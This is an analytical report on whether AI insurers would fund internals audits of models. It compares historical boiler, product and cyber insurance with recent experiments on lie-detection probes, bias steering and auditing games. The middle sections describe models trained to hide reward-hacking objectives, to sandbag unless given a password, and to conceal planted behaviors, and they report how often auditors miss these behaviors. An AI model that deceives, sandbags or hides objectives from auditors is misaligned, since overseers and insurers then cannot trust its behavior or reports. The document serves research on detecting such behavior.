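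A worse accident followed at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, where a Hartford inspector had examined the inside of a boiler in December 1904 and declared it safe. The boiler exploded the following March, a day after the factory put it back into service, killing 58 people. The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905) attributes the explosion to a hidden lap-joint crack that was perhaps impossible to detect. Hartford owned the magazine and had an interest in that conclusion, but two state inspectors also testified at the inquest that no known test could find such cracks.

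Hartford had already traced the cracks to the way workmen hammered cold plates into shape, sent printed warnings to boiler makers, and specified what kind of steel they should use. According to the National Board, an organization of boiler inspectors, Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules after the Brockton explosion, and the first national code for stationary boilers followed in 1915. By inspecting the insides of thousands of boilers, an insurer could also learn which manufacturing practices made them dangerous.

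### Standard tests for electrical goods and cars

When electricity brought new fire hazards, property insurers paid for standards and certification rather than an inspection of every appliance. The best-known result is Underwriters Laboratories, which began in Chicago in 1894 with fire insurers' support. Its engineers may open a product to check the insulation, but much of their work is standard testing, such as checking whether a device overheats under a set load. Fire underwriters also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how state and local governments turn that association's model codes into law, while insurers grade how strictly each community enforces them.

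Car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, which crashes cars under controlled conditions and publishes ratings. CSIS says the ratings have influenced car design for decades. Trout says insurers' support for crash ratings and airbag laws contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. It is unclear how much insurers contributed, because roads, seat belts and emergency medicine also improved, and the institute existed for less than half of the century.

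Behavioral tests suited these products because engineers could reproduce the relevant accident in a laboratory. A crash test shows what happens to a dummy in the driver's seat, which is close to what the insurer wants to know, and engineers can run it without understanding how every weld behaves. Insurers can also use one test for every policy on the same model, and they share the bill, so the cost per policy is small.

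A similar laboratory for AI could test each widely used model once for the whole insurance industry, but the models might recognize the tests. Most products cannot recognize a test, but Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Researchers first noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the open road, not by examining the software. An AI insurer worried about test recognition might likewise begin by paying for more realistic behavioral tests.

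### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance began largely as cover for legal bills. In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to report breaches of personal data, and customers who learned that someone had stolen their information began to sue. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, cite a 2015 survey by the Ponemon Institute in which breached companies spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people. Because companies had to disclose these breaches, insurers knew much more about them than about ransomware or espionage, which most victims could keep quiet.

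American officials hoped insurers would make computer networks safer, as they had done with buildings. Insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked, then give discounts to clients who adopted them. At a 2012 meeting, the Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to make the cyber insurance market grow.

Underwriters relied on long questionnaires. One common question is whether the company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company can honestly answer yes while an old account remains unprotected, or say that it encrypts its data when it does so badly. To find such gaps, someone has to check how the company has configured its systems, and check again when the systems change.

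Insurers did not expect the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and many policyholders' premiums doubled or tripled. Insurers have since agreed on controls that clients must have, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which is software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. But these requirements are of limited use unless insurers can check that clients meet them. CSIS says the market took about 20 years to mature and still did not develop the verification system that underwriters needed to make clients reduce their risk.

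Hacking risk was harder to assess than boiler corrosion, partly because hackers adapt to new defenses. Insurers also struggled to learn from the claims they had already paid.

When a client suffers a breach, its insurer may supply a lawyer to oversee the technical investigation. Legal privilege, which protects certain confidential communications with lawyers and some work done for a lawsuit, can keep the investigators' findings out of discovery. The lawyer may also discourage investigators from recording what went wrong or which safeguards were in place, in case the other side obtains the evidence. Schwarcz and Wolff say this has left gaps in insurers' claims data. Trout adds that lawyers sometimes stop investigators from sharing their findings even with the client. These practices may help the client in court, but they leave the insurer unable to tell whether clients with a particular safeguard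 suffer fewer or smaller losses.

Boiler explosions were harder to hide. Hartford's inspectors could examine the fragments, and the company published what it learned. British boiler insurers had a commercial reason to draw attention to owners' negligence, because owners who feared liability bought more insurance. Fressoz notes that French state engineers, by contrast, often blamed workers for explosions that might otherwise have exposed the engineers' own poor monitoring.

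Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurance has helped companies pay for incidents and avoid liability but has done little to make their systems more secure. In 2022 the United States passed a law requiring reports of cyber incidents affecting critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff see the law as an admission that the government could not leave data collection to insurers. They want mandatory reporting and audits for AI from the start.

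Trout thinks cyber insurers learned, though slowly. They have agreed on which controls to require, and they now scan clients' systems continuously and work with cloud companies that already hold much of the information they need. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks in the 2010s helped make multi-factor authentication standard. CSIS, despite its criticism of verification, goes further and says underwriters' demands determined how companies practiced cybersecurity while Congress failed to pass broad legislation.

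These views are less opposed than they look, because insurers can spread a useful safeguard without checking that every client has installed it properly. Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable and its losses are under control, but an insurer can achieve both by raising premiums or limiting cover, without its clients becoming safer. Comparing losses at similar companies with and without a given control would provide better evidence, but this is difficult if lawyers have kept the causes out of the records. Even in the favorable account, insurers improved their information by automating checks and using data that others already had, so an AI insurer seems more likely to monitor an agent's logs than to commission a study of its circuits.

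### When insurers found it worth looking inside

The main differences between the cases are these:

| | Steam boilers | Electrical goods and cars | Computer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of loss | Corrosion, wear and cracks in metal | Electrical faults and collisions | Attackers who change their methods |
| Usual check | Regular visits, some internal | Standard tests of each product | Questionnaires, later automated scans |
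| Evidence from losses | Wreckage and public inquests | Visible fires and crashes | Unreported incidents and privileged investigations |
| Who paid for research | Specialist insurers | Groups of insurers | Competing insurers, with little shared data |

For internal inspection, it was most important to understand how the equipment failed. A boiler inspector who found a thin plate knew why it was dangerous and how to fix it, while an AI auditor who finds a feature associated with deception may know neither. Even this understanding is not enough if the inspector cannot see the defect, as the Brockton boiler explosion showed.

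Inspection was also cheap, at 17 shillings a year, about half what the Manchester association charged. It was practical too, since the owner could shut down the boiler and let the inspector in. Corrosion usually develops slowly, so one internal examination a year could be useful. Access to an AI model's weights is usually harder to get, and models change much faster than boilers.

Loss data helped, but insurers could start without much of it. Hartford's founders had only limited English experience and set their first rates largely by judgment. Trout gives a more extreme example: by the 1970s, nuclear insurers with very little data estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years. But boiler and nuclear insurers could draw on engineering knowledge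 of how the equipment failed, and AI insurers have much less knowledge of how AI systems fail.

It is harder to judge how much the insurer's size matters. Hartford was the only boiler insurer in the United States for its first 17 years, so it could keep much of the benefit of its research. But several British companies competed for the same business and still made regular inspections, so competition does not always lead to superficial checks. This was probably because owners wanted the inspections. Fitch says inspection mainly benefited the owner, by preserving the boilers and keeping the plant running safely. Cyber insurers' clients, by contrast, tended to regard a thorough assessment as an intrusion. A bank might welcome an internals audit that explained why its coding agent kept making certain mistakes and helped the developer correct them, even if the saving on the bank's premium was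 small.

These cases show that insurers will pay for internal inspection when it finds repairable defects that an external test misses. Hartford could point to badly corroded boilers in places where the law already required pressure tests. To make the same case for AI, auditors would have to find dangerous defects in models that had passed good behavioral tests. The cases cannot establish how likely AI insurers are to do the same, because they are few, they were not a random sample of technologies, and none of the products had to carry out open-ended tasks.

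## Experiments comparing access to internals with behavioral tests

For AI, the closest equivalent to Hartford's evidence from corroded boilers is an experiment on a model with a defect that researchers already know about. They compare how well examiners find the defect with and without access to the model's internals. Such experiments can estimate *g*, the gain in detection that largely determines the value of an internals audit to an insurer. Published results vary widely by audit question, and in some experiments the examiners did worse with the extra tools.

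### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues study three resources that an auditor might negotiate for: access to the model, data (the number of queries or transcripts) and compute, measured by the size of the auditor's detector, a small neural network. Access to the hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output, starts with the layer nearest the output. The researchers train a detector for each combination of resources and score it on cases it has not seen. If two combinations give the same score, the auditor can trade one resource for another.

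In one task, the auditor had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, which can range from 0 to 1. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with varying gaps and gave the detector between 4 and 100 queries with the model's responses. More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger detector reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the detector had at least 10,000 parameters. An auditor can compute the gap from outputs alone, so one who wants a better estimate should usually ask for more queries.

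Access mattered much more when the developer might cheat. In this setting, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, one that is as similar as possible but gets the opposite decision with about the same confidence. Goyal and colleagues score detection by AUROC, which measures how well a detector separates two classes (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). A detector that saw only the model's decisions stayed at about 0.50, however much data or compute it had. On average, the raw score behind the decision added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Detection with full access therefore averaged roughly 0.69, which is still weak. It improved with more queries, up to about 100 per model.

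The activations are useful in this task because many consistent numbers are harder to fake than one answer, and they are useful even if nobody understands what they mean. An auditor who could run the model independently would not need a detector, since they could enter the query and compare the result with the reported one. A buyer worried about this kind of fraud should ask for an independent run, which would create no work for interpretability researchers.

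Lie detection is closer to what a buyer of language models might want. Goyal and colleagues used labeled conversations with four open-weight models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. In each conversation, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the model has separate instructions to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The detector receives the question and the reply but not the instructions.

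With 100 transcripts and the activations of one hidden layer, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it reached 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035. An auditor might therefore get most of the benefit from the activations of a single layer, which a developer may be more willing to share than its weights. But the benefit depended on the model, as full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model and only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, for which the reply text alone already gave 0.91.

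The comparison probably overstates how much access to activations helps, because the text-only detector is weak. It receives a compressed count of the word pieces in the question and reply, so it has no good way to judge whether the statement is true. A person or a capable language model could look up the fact, or ask the audited model again without the instructions to deceive. Goyal and colleagues' contour plots also show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, and an auditor who didn't already know the right answers could not tell which run was best.

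A more serious problem was that the same detectors did much worse on other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, which means that a randomly chosen lie looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply only two times in three. When a model under similar pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the detectors for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. More training data usually made the results slightly worse, as did access to hidden layers for this last kind of lie.

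Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors had partly learned to recognize the instruction to lie. Recognizing that instruction would be of little use to an insurer, because the lies that lead to claims will mostly be ones the model was not told to tell. The drop from 0.99 to 0.67 also means an auditor could report an excellent score on its own validation data and still miss most of what the client was worried about.

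### Bias and other faults in decisions

An auditor can easily measure a fairness gap when changing an applicant's gender means editing one field. But a language model may also infer gender or race from a name, a dialect or a turn of phrase, and an auditor can't list every cue. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) tried to avoid this problem by changing the model's internal representation of gender or race. They gave small open-weight models four tasks: judging defendants, rating loan applicants, admitting students and answering medical exam questions.

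Their behavioral test varied the person's stated gender or race, or a cue to it, and compared the average results. For the white-box test, they set explicit mentions to neutral or removed them, and then altered the activation *h* at one layer:

*h*′ = (*h* − ρ*v̂*) + λ*v*

The researchers extracted *v*, a direction that represents gender or race, from a separate set of texts, and *v̂* is *v* scaled to length one. ρ measures how far the activation already leans in that direction, so subtracting ρ*v̂* makes the activation neutral. They moved λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, for example from masculine to feminine, and recorded the model's decision at each step. The bias score is the slope of the decisions against λ. A model that ignores gender should have a slope close to zero.

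The table below gives their results for gender in credit scoring, in percentage points. A negative score means the model rated women as bad risks less often than men. The second column comes from a better behavioral test that left out the applicant's stated gender and used names held almost only by women or almost only by men.

| Model | Stated gender | Names | Steering | Steering, second vector |
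|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

An auditor who changed only the stated gender would have found almost no bias in Llama and would have got the direction of bias wrong for Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance. Steering revealed the bias in Llama and the correct direction in Fin-Llama3. Cyberey and colleagues also found that steering barely changed the influence of other facts about the applicant, such as credit history, whereas adding names changed that influence more. In the admissions and medical tasks, where the behavioral test found little bias, steering mostly found little too, so steering doesn't indicate bias in every task.

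But the test using names produced most of the same finding for Llama without access to activations. It is arguably also better evidence of harm, since real loan applicants have names, while banks don't adjust λ when they decide on loans. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the steering score is the change per unit of λ, which depends on how the researchers scaled the vector, and the behavioral score is a difference between two groups of applicants. This evidence suggests that an auditor could use steering to check whether a simple bias test has missed something, then design a better behavioral test to show how much it matters.

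For smaller predictive models, even that may be unnecessary. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, using records from a trial of 19,435 patients. They also made 24 copies, each with one planted fault, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed or a group of patients whose risk the model underestimated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times without being told about the planted faults. It could only submit data for invented patients and read the predictions.

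It found the fault in 69 of 72 runs, typically in about 16 minutes. Liu and Yang also gave it the weights of two clean neural networks to see whether its descriptions improved. With the weights, the descriptions reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the models' predictions, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. A program written for the task by people who knew what kinds of faults to look for found all 24.

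False alarms were a bigger problem than missed faults. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because the irregularity existed but was too small to count. An insurer using such an audit would have to pay someone to verify each report, though this would only require more queries to the model. The models tested had 25 inputs and could not detect that they were being tested, so the result applies much more to a hospital's risk calculator or a bank's credit score than to a coding agent.

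### Searching for hidden behavior

Someone auditing a credit model knows what to look for, but the bank's coding agent could have a flaw nobody has thought of. Researchers simulate the second situation with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a secret flaw and another tries to identify it.

The best-known game is from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit the scoring systems used in AI training and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams discovered the objective. Goyal and colleagues note that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to ordinary query access failed. People often mention this result first when arguing for internals audits, but it does not separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, which could contain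 plain-text clues to the objective. The game also involved only one model and one losing team.

In a later game, the auditors misclassified four of five models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the UK AI Security Institute, studied sandbagging, which means performing worse on a test than one can. A red team prepared the five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. It also taught models harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running deception probes on the activations. It identified one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three honest models.

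The probes detected deception in one sandbagger across many tasks, and Taylor and colleagues consider them significantly more effective than the black-box methods. However, the harmless habits also triggered the probes, and the blue team found the results hard to calibrate and trust. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, the team classified two of the five correctly, which is worse than chance. It had spent a total of 48 person-hours per model.

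Retraining was the most effective detection method the blue team tried. Training on a single correct worked example restored every sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. That ambiguity might not matter to a customer who only wanted to know the worst the model could do.

These games are too small to yield detection rates. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the search thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to confess it. The behaviors included flattering every user and subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It then made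 ten guesses about the behavior, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings of documents, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Two similar black-box tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. No white-box tool did as well. Steering the model toward honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the steered model admitted to misbehavior it did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

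White-box tools helped most on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, which conceal their flaws well and would therefore interest an insurer most, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

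Some individual results were more encouraging for access to internals. One group of models was quietly skeptical of AI regulation, and on one of these models the investigator noticed this in only 1 of 16 runs. It noticed in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed that features related to AI governance were active, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But with two of the black-box tools, it noticed in 15 runs each.

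The investigator sometimes failed to use good evidence from internals. When one model was secretly writing code that only handled known test cases, the sparse autoencoder surfaced features about the format of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable investigators might make better use of such clues. They also gave the investigator only one additional tool at a time, so their experiment doesn't show what buyers need to know, which is how much an activation oracle adds for an auditor who already has the best black-box tools.

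Part of the apparent benefit of white-box methods may come from prompting a model to reveal information, which an auditor could also do by asking it better questions. *Pando* (2026) tries to separate this effect from the benefit of access to internals, using 720 models whose decisions follow small decision trees. When the models explained their decisions faithfully, asking them worked at least as well as every white-box method tested. *Pando* also includes models that give no explanation or a false one, and it analyzes why most white-box methods failed despite having access to the internals.

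### How realistic the planted flaws are

Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training a finished model on that flaw alone. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, suspected this leaves unusually obvious traces in the activations. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each quirk they used seven training methods, adjusted so that the quirk appeared about equally often in the models' answers, and then tried to discover it with four white-box tools.

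How well the tools worked depended heavily on the training method, as well as on the quirk and the underlying model. They often did worse when the quirk was introduced during the model's ordinary training than when it was added later, and they generally did much worse when the model learned the quirk from another model's answers. Real flaws presumably arise more often from ordinary training than from training designed to instill them, so scores from most auditing games probably overstate how well white-box tools work. Szablewski and colleagues used models of about a billion parameters, and results may differ for larger ones.

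Another way to avoid the problem is to study behavior that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, searched the responses for oddities and edited the prompts to find what caused them. In one case, Google's Gemma was explaining a script with a function whose inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers the function could return. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the names had evidently misled it.

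They used cases like this to test three tools that read activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and Anthropic's method for translating activations into text. An AI predictor saw a conversation and a proposed edit, then predicted whether the edit would change the model's behavior. None of the tools made the predictor more accurate than it was when it read the conversation alone. This result held for both audited models and for predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

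The tools usually detected the relevant concepts but rarely connected them. Among edits that changed the behavior, the cause was explicit in the translated activations in only 0.6% of cases. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which developed one of the tools, so they had little reason to want a negative result.

The study excluded steering and activation patching, because a predictor that could intervene on the model might come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result therefore covers only methods that read activations, and causal methods might do better. But an auditor who can query the model can make the edit and see what happens. A complete investigation of this kind costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model. Any internals method has to compete with that price, except where the auditor cannot think of the right edit to try.

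### Whether an auditor could sign the findings

A buyer or insurer who relies on an audit needs some assurance that another competent auditor would reach the same conclusion. Cyberey and colleagues tested this by extracting a second steering vector for race from a different set of texts. In the judicial task, Ministral's bias score for convictions was 6.61 with one vector and 6.39 with the other, close enough for most purposes. For Saul-7B, a model built for legal texts, the scores were 19.66 and 4.62. If a contract set the limit at 5 points, Saul-7B would pass or fail depending on which vector the auditor used.

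Behavioral tests can be even less consistent. When Cyberey and colleagues changed the defendant's dialect, Saul-7B's score was 2.91, meaning slightly more convictions for speakers of African American English. When they stated the defendant's race instead, the score was −14.70, a bias in the opposite direction. The two steering vectors agreed on the direction of the bias. Their results for Saul-7B probably differed because the vectors came from different layers and had different scales, so a standard that fixed the layer, the texts and the scaling might remove much of the discrepancy. Auditors have no such standard to cite, and the results of a fixed procedure can be consistent but wrong.

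Explanations of why a model did something are harder to standardize because several can fit the same behavior, as in the steering experiment on GPT-OSS-20b. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note two problems with sparse autoencoders. The features they find differ between training runs, and it is unclear whether there is one correct set of features to find, which is the problem of identifiability.

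This may not matter if the buyer only wants to know whether a safeguard works, because two auditors could disagree about the circuit behind a refusal and still agree that the model refuses. But it matters a great deal to a buyer who wants to know what a model intended, as the bank would if its coding agent reported results it had never obtained. One auditor might find a feature for deception and another a feature for role-play, and both might show that their feature affects the output.

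Recent work may remove one source of disagreement by showing that single neurons are easier to interpret than researchers thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a model's computation using as few active neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

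Neurons are attractive for auditing because they are part of the model, so two auditors with the same weights have the same neurons. The auditors could still disagree about what a neuron represents or how much it contributes to a decision. Nobody has yet repeated the auditing games with neurons in place of sparse autoencoders to see whether auditors find more.

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sets out eight requirements for an audit that regulators could rely on. They cover four stages of the work:

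- Experts in the field where the model will operate define the safety properties it should have.
- Technical auditors locate the circuits responsible for those properties and validate them.
- The auditors translate their explanation into the experts' terms and estimate how much of the behavior it covers.
- After any correction, they check that it lasts and has no harmful side effects.

The paper concludes that current methods fail two of the eight requirements. They cannot automatically locate circuits at the scale of large models, and they cannot translate findings faithfully into the experts' concepts with a measure of coverage. A coverage estimate would be especially important to an underwriter. If an auditor found a sound circuit that explained 60% of an agent's decisions to ask permission before deleting files, the insurer would still have to cover the other 40%, which might well be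 the unusual decisions that lead to claims.

Some supporters of mechanistic evidence have more modest aims. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioral evidence cannot verify the safety claims that regulators want checked, and proposes adding narrow findings about a model's internals to the reports that outside evaluators already write. Each finding would have to relate to a particular claim and be reproducible by others. The paper argues that this is feasible now with a cooperative developer, but treats reproducibility as an open question when a law compels the developer to give access. It suggests a two- to three-year pilot and describes the proposal as a hypothesis to test.

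The sandbagging game came closest to requiring auditors to sign off on their conclusions. To win outright, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and no more than 50% confident that any honest model was. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that scored at least four out of seven for legibility. These requirements are reasonable for a report that could make a developer lose a large contract, but the blue team fell well short of them.

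Today, an auditor could reasonably certify only that a particular probe, with a known error rate on a particular kind of lie, raised no alarms on a given set of conversations with one version of the model. An insurer might find that useful if it had received claims caused by that kind of lie. The certificate would give very little assurance that the model is honest in general, given how badly Goyal and colleagues' detectors did on unfamiliar lies.

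### Which questions need internals

The experiments support different kinds of access for different audit questions:

| Audit question | Most useful method so far | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Do average outcomes differ between groups? | More queries | Outputs |
| Does a small predictive model contain a faulty rule? | Systematic queries, with each reported fault checked | Outputs |
| Do indirect cues to gender or race affect decisions? | Tests with names and dialects, with steering as a check | Outputs, plus activations for the check |
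| Did the developer report the model's real answers? | An independent run of the model | Ability to run the weights |
| Is the model hiding a capability? | Brief retraining on correct examples | Ability to change the weights |
| Is the model telling a familiar kind of lie? | A probe | Activations from one or more layers |
| Does the model have a flaw nobody has thought of? | Large numbers of varied prompts | Outputs |

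Only the probe uses activations as its main evidence. Independent runs and retraining require control of the weights, but the auditor judges the results by the model's outputs. If buyers demanded everything in the table, developers would have to give auditors much more access to their models than they do now, and most of the resulting work would still be behavioral testing.

The table doesn't cover what a model knew or suspected when it acted. An agent that sincerely believes it is in a simulation and one that only says so can produce the same transcript, and repeating the test won't distinguish them if the model recognizes the test. Internals are the natural place to look for the difference, and Anthropic has tried to find it there by reading activations. But none of these experiments measured how often such readings are correct in a model that nobody had trained to misbehave, partly because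 researchers rarely have an independent way to know what the model believed.

In the earlier example of a thousand companies seeking cover, an audit that raised detection by 30 percentage points was worth about $55,000 per applicant. The most favorable average for white-box tools in *AuditBench* was a gain of 6.7 points over ordinary chat, which would be worth about $8,500 with the same losses and false alarms. This conversion is rough, because identifying a hidden behavior is not the same as deciding whether to insure a company. On the same group of models, the best behavioral tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs, a gain of 46.4 points, so an insurer who could pay for only one kind of test should buy the behavioral one.

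## What AI insurers ask for in policies and underwriting

Few insurers are choosing between behavioral tests and internals audits yet. Many are still deciding whether to cover AI losses at all, and many already cover them without intending to. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning it came from cyber, professional liability and other policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. An insurer providing silent cover may not know that a client has an AI agent, and would then have no reason to investigate how the agent works.

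### The spread of exclusions

American businesses usually carry general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage someone's property. Many insurers build these policies from standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Of the other two, one applies only to advertising injury and the other only to products and completed work. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) notes that the broad form defines generative AI as any system trained on data that can create content, including code. The bank's coding agent would therefore meet the definition.

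Insurers took up the exclusions quickly. By April, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use the forms or their own equivalents. Rosanes cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026. CSIS says more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests. These numbers count filings rather than policies, so they don't show how many businesses have lost cover. AIG, for instance, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

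CSIS also reproduces a chart of 14 kinds of AI loss against eight kinds of policy and counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This is weak evidence that insurers are retreating from AI coverage, because the chart adapts work that the broker Aon published in 2023, before the ISO forms existed, and many of the gaps are ordinary divisions between policies. Employment insurance, for example, would not normally cover a patent dispute.

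Under the broad ISO form, an insurer may refuse a claim because the loss arose from generative AI, however carefully the client tested the system. A proposed exclusion from W.R. Berkley goes further and applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under either exclusion, a business that had paid for an internals audit would lose the same cover as one that had done nothing. An exclusion also costs the insurer much less than an audit, since the insurer loses only the premiums of clients who leave.

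Lyons expects disputes over which losses arise out of AI, and some may require technical evidence. But the parties would mostly argue about whether an AI system contributed to the loss, and ordinary records could often settle that. If the bank's agent deleted a customer's files, its logs should record the deletion.

The exclusions could still help auditors indirectly. A business that loses silent cover must go without or buy a policy that explicitly covers AI, and the insurer selling it has to assess the risk. Cyber insurance grew in the same way, after insurers excluded cyber risks from other policies. ISO has since begun drafting exclusions for AI agents too.

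### How much cover is available

Policies that explicitly cover AI still have low limits. CSIS puts the highest limits in the specialist market at $25 million to $50 million per client, which restricts how much an insurer could save by paying for an audit. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks through Aon, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle one copyright dispute. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money for such costs instead of relying on insurers, which would leave them with no outside underwriter to satisfy.

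OpenAI's policy is the kind most likely to involve an internals audit, because OpenAI holds the weights and the limit is high enough to justify an expensive examination. But insurers and brokers negotiate such policies in private. The limit and the broker were reported, but not what OpenAI had to show the underwriters. They may have asked about activations, or accepted a presentation and a list of safeguards instead.

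Insurers of deployers have a different problem, because developers can limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS says other developers offer comparable terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. If a faulty model costs the bank $10 million, the bank's insurer may recover very little of it from the developer. The insurer therefore has a reason to learn about the model's faults in advance, but this doesn't give it a right to inspect the model.

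### Why generative AI is hard to insure

The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, assessed generative AI against nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, set out in 1982. Five concern the insurer's ability to estimate losses: whether losses occur at random, how large they could be, how large they are on average, how often they happen, and how much more the client knows than the insurer. Two concern premiums and coverage limits, and two concern public policy and law.

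In its own summary, the Geneva Association singles out three problems: the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and the client's information advantage. CSIS lists the same three in one passage but replaces the average loss with loss frequency in another. In its full report, the association is more optimistic about frequency and expects enough losses in the medium term for insurers to make estimates. It also calls its ratings subjective and open to debate.

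An internals audit would do little to limit or predict the size of losses. The maximum loss is high largely because so many businesses use the same few models. An audit might find a defect before it caused thousands of failures at once, but those businesses would still depend on the same model. Average losses are hard to estimate because similar errors can have very different consequences, and an underwriter couldn't predict from a model's activations how much a claimant will demand. Air Canada had to pay a customer 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a refund policy, while Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI-written search summaries.

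The information problem looks more promising for auditors, but insurers lack information much more basic than an internals audit would provide. CSIS quotes a 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants, which concluded that insurers often could not tell whether a client was using AI in its ordinary business. More questions on the application form would help. The Geneva Association also found that businesses that used generative AI heavily or had suffered severe failures showed more demand for insurance. This suggests adverse selection, which an insurer could begin to address by asking clients about their past failures.

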